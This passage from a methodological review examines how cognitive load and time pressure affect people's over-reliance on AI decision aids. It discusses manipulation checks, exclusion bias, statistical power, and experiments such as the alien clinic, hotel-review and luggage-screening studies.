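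Checks also misclassify some respondents. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalysed a survey experiment with four attention checks. Between 69% and 81% of respondents passed each check, but the correlations between the checks were only 0.41 to 0.47, so many people who passed one failed another.

### Measures of load

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed they felt), performance, effort and frustration. In the original version they also compare the scales in pairs to determine how much each one counts towards a total score, but many researchers skip this step. For load experiments the separate scales are more informative than a total, because remembering a string of digits should raise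 mental demand and a deadline should raise temporal demand, but neither should affect physical demand much.

People usually fill in the questionnaire after the task, so their ratings reflect everything that happened during it, not only the load. Load can also lower the ratings by changing how people behave. A hurried reviewer who stops checking the AI's recommendations and accepts them all has less to do, and may rate the task as easy. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked people to rate the difficulty of each loan application they judged with an AI's help. People rated applications as easier when the AI displayed high confidence, although these may have been the clearer cases. Cau and Spano call this rating cognitive load, but a single question about difficulty can't show whether the reviewer was under load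 or the case was hard.

Recall accuracy is a more direct measure of memory load, and it is ambiguous in a different way. If a participant forgets the digits, the number may have been too long for her, or she may have dropped it, and the load with it, to concentrate on the X-ray. To tell these apart, researchers can also measure recall when people have nothing else to do. The following invented results for a seven-digit number would call for different readings:

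| Recall with no other task | Recall while judging X-rays | Over-reliance, compared with one digit | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | Same | People managed both tasks, or wrote the digits down |
| 90% | 88% | Higher | They kept the digits at the expense of the X-rays |
| 90% | 50% | Same | They dropped the digits to protect the X-ray task |
| 45% | 40% | Same | The number was too long for most people |

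Scoring each digit separately also helps, because all-or-nothing scoring treats someone who recalled six of seven digits, and so was under load, the same as someone who typed at random. Researchers could also vary the payment for recall. If a larger reward improves recall and worsens judgement, people are shifting effort from judgement to recall.

Response times are the obvious way to check whether time pressure worked, though a shorter time doesn't show what people cut from their evaluation. Response times are harder to interpret under memory load, because holding digits in mind can slow people's reasoning, but wanting to be done with the digits can make them hurry. If both happen, the average response time may not change.

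Physiological measures don't depend on what people report. Pupils widen with mental effort, heart rhythm changes under strain, and electroencephalography (EEG), which researchers have also used to study AI advice, records electrical activity at the scalp. But pupils also respond to brightness, which makes their size hard to interpret when the task is to look at X-rays, and heart rhythm also changes with movement and nervousness. EEG needs equipment that few online participants own. None of these signals shows whether a person was working hard on the digits or on the AI's recommendation.

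### A worked case

Pilli and Nallur combined several of these measures in their chatbot experiment, although participants did not judge AI advice. Participants answered either simple yes-or-no questions or the complex ones about four interlinked musicians (or banks, properties or apps), and then made an unrelated choice. One study tested framing, where a change of wording shifts people's choices, and another tested status quo bias, the preference for whichever option is described as the current one.

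The complex dialogue felt harder to participants. In the status quo study, average mental demand rose from 1.97 to 3.28, or 1.08 standard deviations. In the framing study, mental demand rose by 0.85 standard deviations and temporal demand by only 0.26, which fits a burden on memory and reasoning better than one on time. People in the complex condition of the status quo study also took 0.59 standard deviations longer to respond.

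The measures agreed much less about individuals. Among the 556 people in that condition, reported mental demand and recall accuracy correlated at only 0.105, which means they shared about 1% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Response time and recall correlated at 0.318, or about 10% shared variation. The comparison between groups supports the manipulation, and Pilli and Nallur take these correlations as support too. But a researcher who used recall to pick out the people under load would select a group that hardly differed from the rest in reported demand.

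People who forgot the details reported slightly less demand than those who remembered them. If most of those who forgot had been overwhelmed, they should have reported more. One would expect the lower reports if some of them had not seriously tried to remember, but the correlation is so weak that this is only a hint.

The ratings also cannot show when the demand occurred. The complex dialogue was longer and involved arithmetic, but most of the arithmetic was over before the choice began. Only the instruction to remember the last musician's details carried over into the choice. Participants gave their ratings after choosing and rereading the conversation, so a high score might reflect arithmetic they had already finished.

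Even so, the check makes the study's null result more useful. The complex dialogue strengthened two of the three framing effects but left status quo bias unchanged. Reported demand rose more in the status quo study, so the null result is unlikely to be due to people failing to notice the load. For a choice between job offers, the confidence interval for the change in bias runs from −0.14 to 0.37 in Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two percentages on which 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. This excludes a medium-sized increase but leaves room for a small one.

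### Dropping people who fail

Pilli and Nallur removed 40 of the 1,256 people in the status quo study for failing to recall the scenario. That is too few to bias the comparison much. When many people fail, removing them can undo the random assignment that made the groups comparable, because the load itself affects who fails.

Excluding participants who break the time rules can greatly distort the result, as a dispute about time pressure and generosity shows. In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people contributed more to a common project when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least ten seconds. Bouwmeester and colleagues combined 21 new replications in *Registered Replication Report* (2017). In the hurried group, 65.9% of participants missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of the other group answered too soon. Hurried people contributed 10.37 percentage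 points more than those told to wait when the analysis included only participants who kept to the time rules, but 0.37 points less when it included everyone.

The same thing could easily happen in a study of AI advice. Suppose 50 of 100 hurried reviewers check carefully and accept 20% of wrong recommendations, while the other 50 skim and accept 60%. The deadline changes none of their decisions, so over-reliance is 40%, the same as in an unhurried group. But 40 of the careful reviewers and 10 of the skimmers miss the deadline. If the researchers drop them, over-reliance among the remaining 10 careful reviewers and 40 skimmers is 52%, and the deadline appears to have raised it by 12 points. Dropping people who fail the recall test is similarly risky because those who remain may be the ones who focused on remembering the digits at the expense of the X-rays.

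An intention-to-treat analysis, which includes every participant, keeps the groups comparable but dilutes any real effect. In *Reflections on the Time Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report* (2017), Rand notes that only 34.1% of the hurried group met the deadline. If the deadline had no effect on the others, the average effect across the whole group would be only 34.1% of the effect on those who met it. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.86 points, so under that assumption the data are consistent with a true effect as large as 5.45 points (1.86 / 0.341). Rand also suspects that the visible timer, which he had suggested adding, backfired. People who saw that they had run out of time could still change their answers, and may have answered at random or begun to deliberate.

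He also defends the exclusions. When he adjusted for the personal characteristics that the laboratories had recorded, the difference among compliant participants stayed large, at 11.8 points. But this can't rule out unrecorded characteristics. In a study of AI advice, the most worrying one is the habit of looking for mistakes, which both takes time and directly lowers over-reliance.

Excluding people who fail a memory check can bias results even when both groups fail at similar rates, as Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) show in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*. People who forget a one-digit number are probably not paying attention, while those who forget an eight-digit number may be trying hard, so removing 10% of each group would remove different kinds of people. The bias can run in either direction. When Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey on nuclear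 weapons without dropping anyone, the evidence for its main claim became stronger. *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (2022) describes an experiment in which exclusions appeared to confirm a hypothesis that is probably false.

Aronow and colleagues also show how to calculate the highest and lowest possible averages for people who would have passed in every condition. With the failure rates from the generosity experiments, this would mean averaging only the lowest 29% of contributions from compliant people in the delayed group, then only the highest 29%. Those two averages are likely to be too far apart to support a conclusion.

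Nakamura and Imai propose a way to estimate a treatment's effect on people who actually engaged with it, using at least three imperfect checks of engagement. The method assumes that the checks' errors are unrelated, both among people who engaged and among those who did not, and that the treatment has no effect on people who would not engage under either condition. In a load experiment, recall, response time and reported demand may not meet the first assumption. A slow response gives people longer to forget the digits, which could link response time and recall regardless of how engaged anyone was.

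Participants who drop out partway through pose the same problem as those whom researchers exclude, and having to remember an eight-digit number may drive away more people than having to remember a single digit. *The Online Laboratory* (2010) recommends giving everyone a tedious first phase before the treatments diverge, so that people who are likely to quit do so early. Wolczynski and colleagues recruited 600 people and kept 455, partly because they excluded those who misunderstood the instructions for their own condition. If the two groups started out equal in size, they lost 29% of the group that always received advice and 19% of the other group. The remaining participants in each group had similar self-rated expertise, confidence and initial accuracy, but the groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

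### Checks that change behaviour

Researchers can safely exclude people who fail an attention check given before the treatment, because the load cannot have affected who failed. However, the check may change how people behave afterwards. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, cite evidence that trick questions of the red-and-green kind make people more attentive and systematic in later tasks. This matters a good deal when the outcome is how many AI errors people catch. Cau and Spano's participants passed five attention checks before the loan decisions that counted, which may have made them more alert to traps.

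Manipulation checks can interfere too. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) argue in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* that these checks may amplify or undo a treatment's effect, and that behavioural measures and pilot tests are less risky. Asking a reviewer after every X-ray how rushed she feels reminds her of the clock and perhaps gives her a short rest. Kane and Barabas (2018) are less concerned in *No Harm in Checking*, but their view is based on factual questions about what participants have just read. Such questions needn't make anyone suspicious or draw attention to their state of mind, so the two positions are compatible. For load experiments, a sensible compromise is to record response times and recall throughout, and to ask for workload ratings only after the last decision or in a separate pilot group.

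### How large an effect would the experiment miss?

Even a load that works perfectly can produce an uninformative null result if people see few wrong recommendations. Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment had two AI errors per condition. With 130 people, that number yields 260 answers per condition. If people accept about half of the wrong recommendations and all answers are independent:

standard error of the difference = √(0.25 ÷ 260 + 0.25 ÷ 260) = 4.4 percentage points

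smallest difference detected 80% of the time = (1.96 + 0.84) × 4.4 = 12.3 percentage points

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the wish for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Experiments of this size will usually miss anything under about 12 points. More wrong recommendations per person help, but slowly:

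| Wrong recommendations per person, per condition | Answers per condition | Difference detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 260 | 12.3 points | 21% |
| 4 | 520 | 8.7 points | 36% |
| 8 | 1,040 | 6.1 points | 63% |
| 16 | 2,080 | 4.3 points | 90% |

In reality, answers from the same person resemble each other. If any two of a person's answers have a correlation of 0.3, the 12.3-point threshold falls to about 10 points in a within-person design and rises to 14 in a between-person design with 130 people in each group. In answer-first designs, researchers studying how often people give up a right answer can use only the trials where people started with one. If that happens on 70% of wrong-advice trials, only 182 of the 260 answers count, and the threshold rises from 12.3 to nearly 15 points. If everyone sees the same two wrong recommendations,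 adding participants cannot show whether the result holds for other mistakes.

A confidence interval is more informative about a null result than a statement that the difference was not significant. Suppose over-reliance is 1 point higher under load in the 260-answer experiment. The interval runs from about −8 to +10 points, so load might have made reviewers noticeably better or considerably worse. To rule out a change of 5 points either way, the researchers would need about 770 answers per condition, even if the observed difference were zero.

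### More errors, or a believable AI?

The easiest way to collect more responses to wrong recommendations is to make the AI wrong more often, but participants may notice. Cau and Spano told participants that the AI was 83% accurate but deliberately selected cases on which it was right only 62.5% of the time. The practice round had the same error rate and revealed the correct answer after each decision. Across both rounds, participants saw six errors in 16 cases. An AI that was 83% accurate would make at least that many errors only about 4% of the time, so an observant participant had good reason to doubt the stated figure.

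Even with this many errors, the study had little data on over-reliance. Each of the six groups had 48 people, and each person saw three wrong recommendations in the main round. By the same calculation as before, comparing over-reliance between two of the groups with AI help would usually miss a difference of less than 16 points.

An AI that reviewers don't find believable can hide an effect of load. If they have stopped trusting it, they may check every recommendation or ignore them all, which leaves less blind acceptance for load to increase. The comparison between loaded and unloaded reviewers is still fair when load is assigned at random, since both groups see the same errors.

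A realistic error rate makes the experiment longer instead. With the 41-second trials in the memory-load design above, showing each person eight wrong recommendations takes 11 minutes per condition if the AI errs half the time, 27 minutes if it errs once in five cases and 55 minutes if it errs once in ten. At the lowest of these error rates, a design with four conditions would take more than three and a half hours, and fatigue would itself act as a load. Online researchers can recruit more people and show each of them fewer errors. Researchers who study specialists, as Rosbach and colleagues did, can rarely do this.

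## Do people under a time limit follow AI advice more in decision tasks?

The clearest evidence that a time limit makes people accept more bad advice comes from two online experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, in which volunteers prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Cao and colleagues, however, found that people with less time for their final decision followed the AI less. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the time limits applied to different parts of the task.

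### The alien clinic

Each alien had a list of symptoms and a treatment plan, a set of rules linking symptoms to five medicines. One alien was thirsty, bloated and vomiting, with a migraine and brain fog. Under its plan, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and the treatment for low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating was tranquillisers. Tranquillisers were the best choice because they accounted for four of the five symptoms. Vitamins would also have worked, but the rules leading to them accounted for only three. The other medicines were wrong. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for the second-best and 0 for a wrong one.

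The simulated AI recommended one medicine and gave an intermediate step, such as low blood pressure, as its reason. A fifth of its recommendations were wrong and another fifth were second-best, so its average score was 0.70.

These experiments count both accepting a wrong recommendation and accepting a second-best one as over-reliance, although these are quite different mistakes. If the AI had recommended vitamins for this alien, a participant who checked the rules would have found that vitamins worked, but she would have had to check the other medicines as well to discover that tranquillisers were better. Some of the measured over-reliance may therefore come from people who checked the advice, found that it worked and didn't look for a better treatment.

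One group worked without AI. A second saw the AI's advice from the start, and a third answered first and then saw it. A mixed group got one of these three formats at random for each alien. Participants under time pressure had two clocks on the screen. One counted down the whole shift, and the other was an optional 60-second clock for each alien, which turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero. In the answer-first format, participants had a suggested extra 20 seconds to reconsider.

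In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the clocks on screen in every other shift. Among those who saw the advice first, over-reliance was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that chance could explain (p = .13). Taken alone, this result suggests that showing a clock has little effect on over-reliance.

The habit of hurrying carried over into the shifts without clocks. People who began without clocks worked faster in their second clock-free shift, which came after a shift with a clock, than in their first. About half the participants began with clocks, so both of their clock-free shifts came after a shift with a clock, while for everyone else only one of the two did. About three quarters of the shifts meant to be unhurried therefore came from people who had already worked against the clock.

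For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues assigned 316 people to work either with clocks or without them for a single 20-minute shift. These are the averages from both experiments:

| Group and measure | Exp. 1, no clocks | Exp. 1, clocks | Exp. 2, no clocks | Exp. 2, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI: accuracy | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| No AI: seconds per puzzle | 63 | 41 | 86 | 44 |
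| Advice first: over-reliance | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Advice first: accuracy | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Advice first: seconds per puzzle | 48 | 39 | 76 | 41 |
| Answer first: over-reliance | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Answer first: accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Answer first: seconds per puzzle | 65 | 56 | 79 | 55 |
| Mixed: over-reliance | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Mixed: accuracy | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
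| Mixed: seconds per puzzle | 61 | 44 | 76 | 54 |

With advice first, over-reliance rose from 41% to 59% (p = .008). Hurried participants in this format behaved almost identically in the two experiments, taking about 40 seconds per puzzle and accepting 56% to 59% of the bad advice. But unhurried participants took 48 seconds in the first experiment and 76 in the second, as one would expect if the first experiment never had a properly unhurried condition. The comparison isn't perfect, since a five-minute shift may feel rushed even without a clock.

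The size of the effect is uncertain. Each group with AI had roughly 45 people, and the published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval for the rise of about 7 to 29 percentage points. It is also unclear how much of the rise involved plainly wrong advice. Second-best medicines made up half of the bad advice, so they could in principle account for all of an over-reliance rate of 41%, but not 59%. At 59%, people must have followed at least 18% of the plainly wrong recommendations.

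### Why accuracy hardly fell

Without AI, hurried people scored 0.51 and unhurried people scored 0.66. When they saw the AI's advice first, the scores were 0.74 and 0.77. The advice seems to have prevented most of the drop in scores caused by hurrying, even though hurried people accepted far more of the bad advice. But the groups without AI had only about 23 people each, so the true drop without AI could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.28.

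Both results can hold. Bad advice appeared on 40% of puzzles, so an 18-point rise in over-reliance means people accepted bad advice on about 7 more puzzles per 100. With the best medicine replaced each time, average accuracy would fall by 3.6 points if all the extra advice was second-best and by 7.2 if all of it was wrong. But hurried people working alone made many mistakes, so some of the bad advice must have replaced answers that were no better. Following the AI also helped on the 60% of puzzles where it had the best answer.

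At the average pace with advice first, an unhurried participant treated about 16 aliens in 20 minutes and a hurried one about 29. Multiplying by average accuracy gives total scores of roughly 12 and 22. The unhurried participant accepted between two and three bad recommendations, and the hurried one about seven. A clinic with a long queue might accept more errors in order to treat more patients, but that would be a poor trade if a single wrong prescription could kill someone.

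The advice-first results can't show whether time pressure made people more willing to defer to the AI. These participants didn't give their own answer first, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed with it. The drop in unaided accuracy suggests that hurried people had also worked out less for themselves and so had fewer grounds for objecting. Either effect would increase over-reliance, and both probably played a part.

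### Does answering first protect hurried people?

Among participants under time pressure, over-reliance was 59% when they saw the AI's advice first and 44% when they answered first (p = .04). Without a time limit, the gap was only 5 percentage points, and the three groups with AI didn't differ reliably. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that under time pressure, seeing the advice first becomes quicker than answering first but leads to more over-reliance, while accuracy stays similar.

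Time pressure may well increase over-reliance more when people see the advice first, but an experiment of this size can't establish that. Under time pressure, over-reliance rose by 18 points when people saw the advice first and by 8 points when they answered first. The difference between these increases is 10 points, with a standard error of about 9, so the evidence for it is weaker than the separate results suggest.

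The mixed group's results are also hard to explain simply. Without clocks, people in this group over-relied more on recommendations that appeared at the start than did people who received every recommendation that way (p = .001). Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, meaning that people rely more on help they get less often. The effect disappeared when people had clocks, and they suggest that time pressure had already raised over-reliance, so scarcity didn't raise it further. But the mixed group's overall rate didn't rise under time pressure. It went from 50% to 44%, whereas in the first experiment it went from 59% to 65%.

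Differences between people were more consistent. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into a more and a less over-reliant group, and a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without a timer. If the groups were equal in size, the test results imply that a little over two thirds of people stayed in the same group, compared with half by chance. Some of this stability could be due to the format of the advice, which also stayed the same throughout.

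The less over-reliant group scored higher than both the people without AI and the AI alone, while the more over-reliant group did not. This is partly because rejecting bad advice itself improves a person's chance of a high score, but the pattern largely held when Swaroop and colleagues sorted people by their over-reliance in the first ten minutes and measured their accuracy in the remaining time. In the mixed group, over-reliant people under time pressure scored 70% on hard puzzles when they answered before seeing the advice and 55% when they saw the advice first. This analysis was exploratory and the group was small, but the result suggests that the format matters most for people who accept the most bad advice.

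These people are hard to identify in advance. Swaroop and colleagues asked participants about personality, enjoyment of demanding thought and performance under pressure, but none reliably predicted over-reliance. They also report that faster participants over-relied more, but the printed correlations are only −0.04 and −0.02, with p-values below .001. With about 138 people, a p-value of .0008 would require a correlation of about −0.28, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

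### When the clock runs after the first answer

Cao and colleagues studied only the answer-first design, using spatial reasoning problems and quantity estimates, and set separate time limits for the first answer and the final decision. Participants relied on the AI less when they had less time for the final decision, but having less time for the first answer did not consistently make them rely on it more. They generally kept their first answers, though they showed more independence when the task engaged them in logical reasoning.

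When people answer before seeing the AI's advice, they can keep their first answer without doing anything more. To change it, they have to read the advice, compare it with their own reasoning and decide which is better. When the advice comes first, the AI's answer is already available, and working out an alternative takes time. In both designs, hurried people may settle for the answer they already have. The anchoring account predicts this, but the same behaviour could come from saving effort, without any gradual adjustment away from an anchor.

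People who follow AI advice less don't necessarily catch more of its mistakes. A hurried reviewer who never changes her first answer rejects bad advice when that answer is right, but she also rejects all corrections of her own mistakes. If she and the AI make the same mistake, she misses the AI's error even though its advice didn't influence her.

Suppose a reviewer makes 100 two-way choices on which the AI is wrong. Unhurried, she gets 70 of her first answers right, then gives up 30% of those after seeing the advice. Her other 30 first answers already match the AI's wrong ones, and she keeps them. Now suppose that less time to look lowers her correct first answers to 60, and that less time to reconsider lowers her switch rate from 30% to 20%:

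| Time limit applies to | Right first answers | Right answers given up | Final answers matching the AI's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither phase | 70 | 21 | 51 |
| First answer only | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| Final decision only | 70 | 14 | 44 |
| Both phases | 60 | 12 | 52 |

Over-reliance rises by 7 points, falls by 7 or barely changes, depending on which part of the trial is timed. The participant never becomes more willing to switch her answer. An experimenter who set a single time limit for the whole trial would find a change of one point and might conclude that time pressure had no effect, even though it had worsened the participant's first judgement and made her less willing to reconsider.

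Something similar may have happened in the alien clinic, where the time limits covered both phases of the answer-first format. The rise there from 36% to 44% could come largely from worse first answers. With five medicines to choose from, a participant's own mistake would match the AI's less often than in a two-way choice, so worse first answers would have a smaller effect. The limit on reconsidering may also have been too loose to have an effect. Hurried participants took 55 seconds in total, well under the suggested 80, so many probably had time left to think about the advice.

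### Hotel reviews, with and without explanations

Haduong and Smith also used an answer-first design, but their results suggest a different kind of harm. Each of their 302 participants judged 24 hotel reviews, eight of them under the 30-second limit. One group saw only the AI's verdict, a second saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict, and a third read a short explanation that ChatGPT had written.

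The falls in relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance under time pressure were statistically significant only in the ChatGPT group (corrected p = .028 and .009). Haduong and Smith suggest that stress led people to rely more on the advice. That fits the fall in self-reliance, since people gave up more right answers after wrong advice, but not the fall in AI reliance, since people who relied more on the AI would also have accepted more of its right advice, and these participants accepted less.

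The two results make more sense if time pressure makes people worse at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose that unhurried people switch to right advice 40% of the time and to wrong advice 25% of the time, while hurried people switch 32% of the time in both cases. Time pressure would then lower both measures, even though people switch about as often overall, because their switching no longer depends on whether the advice is right.

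The explanations may have made this worse. Haduong and Smith told ChatGPT which verdict to justify, genuine or deceptive, so it wrote an explanation even when the verdict was wrong. Participants with little time left after reading the review may have taken in the verdict without noticing that the reasons didn't fit, though they could equally have skipped the explanation and guessed.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, the p-values are corrected for several comparisons within the ChatGPT group, but not for testing three groups. Multiplying them by three gives about .08 for AI reliance and .03 for self-reliance, so the self-reliance finding is firmer. Second, the task was extremely hard. People usually judge only about 55% of these reviews correctly, when guessing would get 50%, so they know too little to recognise many of the AI's errors even with plenty of time.

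Haduong and Smith's conclusions about payment pressure changed between versions of their paper. In the 2024 version, they compared people on fixed pay with people whose pay depended on their answers, and concluded that higher stakes helped people use the advice appropriately. In the 2025 version, everyone could earn a $0.50 bonus for each correct answer, and people under payment pressure also lost $0.80 for each wrong one. The penalty made people in the ChatGPT group worse at keeping right answers (corrected p = .016), and Haduong and Smith concluded that payment pressure does harm.

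The later result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because the first version compares having money at stake with having none, while the second compares a possible loss with a possible gain. The participants also came from different recruitment platforms. But the reversal does affect how to interpret the time limit results. Participants also lost money for answering late, so the effect of the time limit may not be due to time pressure alone.

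### Drone operators and optional chatbots

People at work often face deadlines they can't overrun. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack. They had 4 or 15 seconds, and the next case began if they ran out of time. In half the conditions, an AI recommendation appeared after they reviewed the scenario but before they decided.

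The operators attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of the morally difficult ones. The researchers report an effect on attack rates only for the type of case. This is weak evidence that the operators withstood time pressure, because an attack rate doesn't measure reliance. An operator who follows one wrong recommendation to attack and another to hold fire ends up with the same rate as one who rejects both. The clear cases also left almost no room for change. The statistics imply that the analysis of attacks covered only about 28 of the 36 operators.

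Time pressure made the operators feel slightly less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 73.3 with 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 with 4. Having AI support lowered it from 75.2 to 69.1. The effect of time pressure is weak evidence of over-reliance, although the researchers take it as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to it. The averages for time pressure include trials without AI, and someone forced to decide in four seconds has reason to feel less responsible with or without advice.

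Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants logic puzzles with tempting wrong answers and a chatbot they were free to ignore. Without telling participants, the researchers made the chatbot right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, reports that half of the 485 people in the second experiment had 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit generally lowered accuracy, but participants still relied heavily on the chatbot. An accurate chatbot made up for some of the accuracy lost to the time limit, while a faulty one lowered accuracy with or without the limit.

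Heavy reliance on AI under a time limit doesn't show that the limit increased reliance. In the first experiment, which had no time limit, people who opened the chat already followed about 80% of its wrong answers, so a limit had little room to raise the figure. When advice is optional, a hurried person might also ask the chatbot less often because typing a question takes time, yet accept more of its answers when she does ask. A single figure for reliance would combine how often people ask with how often they accept the answers.

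### What the timing of the clock explains

Several other results fit the idea that hurried people settle for the answer they already have. Swaroop and colleagues report that in the experiments in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, extra time weakened anchoring on the AI's answer and let people use more of their own knowledge. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* describes a study of older automation in which people accepted or rejected advice on which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They noticed fewer errors in the advice with 12 seconds per decision than with 25. In both cases, people had to find any alternative to the advice within the time limit.

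The pathology experiment with the 10-second countdown is only an apparent exception. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that average reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale where 1 means full agreement with its output. The researchers had an unaided estimate from each person, as in an answer-first design, but it was two weeks old. The staff therefore had no fresh answer to fall back on, much like people who see the advice first.

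It is also unclear why the effect of looking time depended on the task in Cao and colleagues' experiment. People may notice that having less time has hurt their accuracy in some tasks but not in others. Someone who gets a brief look at a crowd knows that she hasn't counted it and may welcome help, while someone who has rushed a spatial puzzle may have an answer that feels right and no reason to doubt it. To test this, researchers would need to compare people's confidence with their accuracy at each time limit.

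Two student theses found mixed results. In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge patterns that resembled QR codes, and found that time pressure reduced their resistance to a poor AI's advice but did not make them rely more on a good AI. In *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, Voorter (2026) found no effect of a timer on how often 71 people took advice in a game of trust. However, the timed block always came second, so practice may have hidden an effect.

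It is also unclear whether people do worse because they have too little time or because they can see a clock. In the alien clinic experiment, hurried participants who saw the advice first took 41 of the suggested 60 seconds. Haduong and Smith's participants took 20 of their 30. Both groups used only about two thirds of their time, so they could have worked more slowly. If a visible countdown makes people careless, a longer limit may not help much. Experiments in which the evidence disappears but answers are untimed avoid this ambiguity.

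## What happens when people have only seconds to inspect an image?

Luggage screeners, passport officers and pathologists all inspect images, often briefly, and software can now make many of the same judgements. Psychologists studied how people use automated aids under time pressure long before the current wave of AI research, and some concluded that time pressure could improve results. They reasoned that people with time to spare overrule a good aid too often, and that people in a hurry benefit from its accuracy because they follow it.

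### The case for hurrying people

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to spot targets in a simulated drone mission with help from an automated aid, and varied the time available and the aid's reliability. Participants with less time depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was not.

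Following a 95% reliable aid on every trial makes a person right 95% of the time, and few people can match that by choosing which recommendations to reject. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), unhurried operators in earlier work tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Hurried operators complied with it and equalled or exceeded its performance. An operator can equal the aid by copying it, but can exceed it only by catching some of its errors.

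People who get used to following an aid under time pressure can keep following it when they have more time. In *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2010), 72 students used a 95% reliable aid in two sessions, each with or without time pressure. Students who were hurried in the first session did equally well in the second with or without time pressure, and kept complying even when they had time to overrule the aid. Complying helped their scores, but the same habit would hurt their performance if the aid later became less reliable, or if their job was to find the 5% of cases it got wrong. A similar carry-over probably hid some of the effect of time pressure in the first alien clinic experiment.

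In the 2013 follow-up, which varied both search difficulty and the time allowed, time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find. People who can see the target for themselves have less to gain from the aid, and hurrying still has its usual drawbacks.

Despite these limits, *Offloading Score* (2026) cites the 2009 experiment, along with newer studies of face matching and pathology, as "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. It uses this claim to validate a new measure of reliance on AI, by giving people either one or four hours for a coding task and checking whether the one-hour group scores higher on the measure. But if time pressure doesn't reliably increase reliance, a good measure could fail this test.

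### Searching luggage against the clock

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found no such benefit from time pressure. Their participants inspected X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. The advice appeared before the inspection in the first experiment and after it, just before the decision, in the second.

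Time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid when the advice came before the inspection, but it harmed only people working alone when the advice came afterward. Performance did not improve under time pressure in either experiment, even with the highly reliable aid, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

Advice shown before the search may do less to reduce the effects of time pressure than advice shown afterward, because it influences how people search. A screener who has just read that a bag is safe may look less carefully, and a short time limit then leaves her little chance of noticing something unexpected. If she searches first, she at least knows how much of the bag she has inspected by the time she sees the advice. To test this explanation, researchers would need to record how people search.

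Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, did record it, but only with advice that came first. Their 45 participants saw each bag in full for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other 10. For half the bags, an aid indicated whether there was a threat. It was right 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one missed threat in each block of 60 bags.

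Accuracy was 90.4% in the unhurried group and 83.7% in the hurried group. Sensitivity, the ability to tell bags with a threat from safe ones, was 2.81 in the unhurried group and 1.96 in the hurried group. Hurried people moved the window faster but still inspected less of the safe bags before deciding. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the threats were in the same quarter of the image. Hurried participants were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the threat was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere, while unhurried participants were equally accurate in both cases.

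The aid also led people to inspect less of the safe bags, but the researchers found no sign that time pressure strengthened this effect. Time pressure worsened performance by about as much with the aid as without it, and time pressure and the aid did not interact on any other measure.

Rieger and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differs from the earlier ones. The earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. The luggage aid was also only moderately reliable and the task was fairly easy, so people did slightly better alone (88.3%) than with the aid (86.3%). The researchers therefore think participants were sensible not to depend on it much.

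That explanation fits the unhurried group better than the hurried one. The aid's sensitivity was 2.59, a little below the unhurried group's average but well above the hurried group's. Hurried participants therefore had good reason to depend on the aid more, but there is no evidence that they did. They saw their own accuracy after each block and knew the aid could make mistakes, but they may not have been able to tell from this that the aid was now better at the task than they were.

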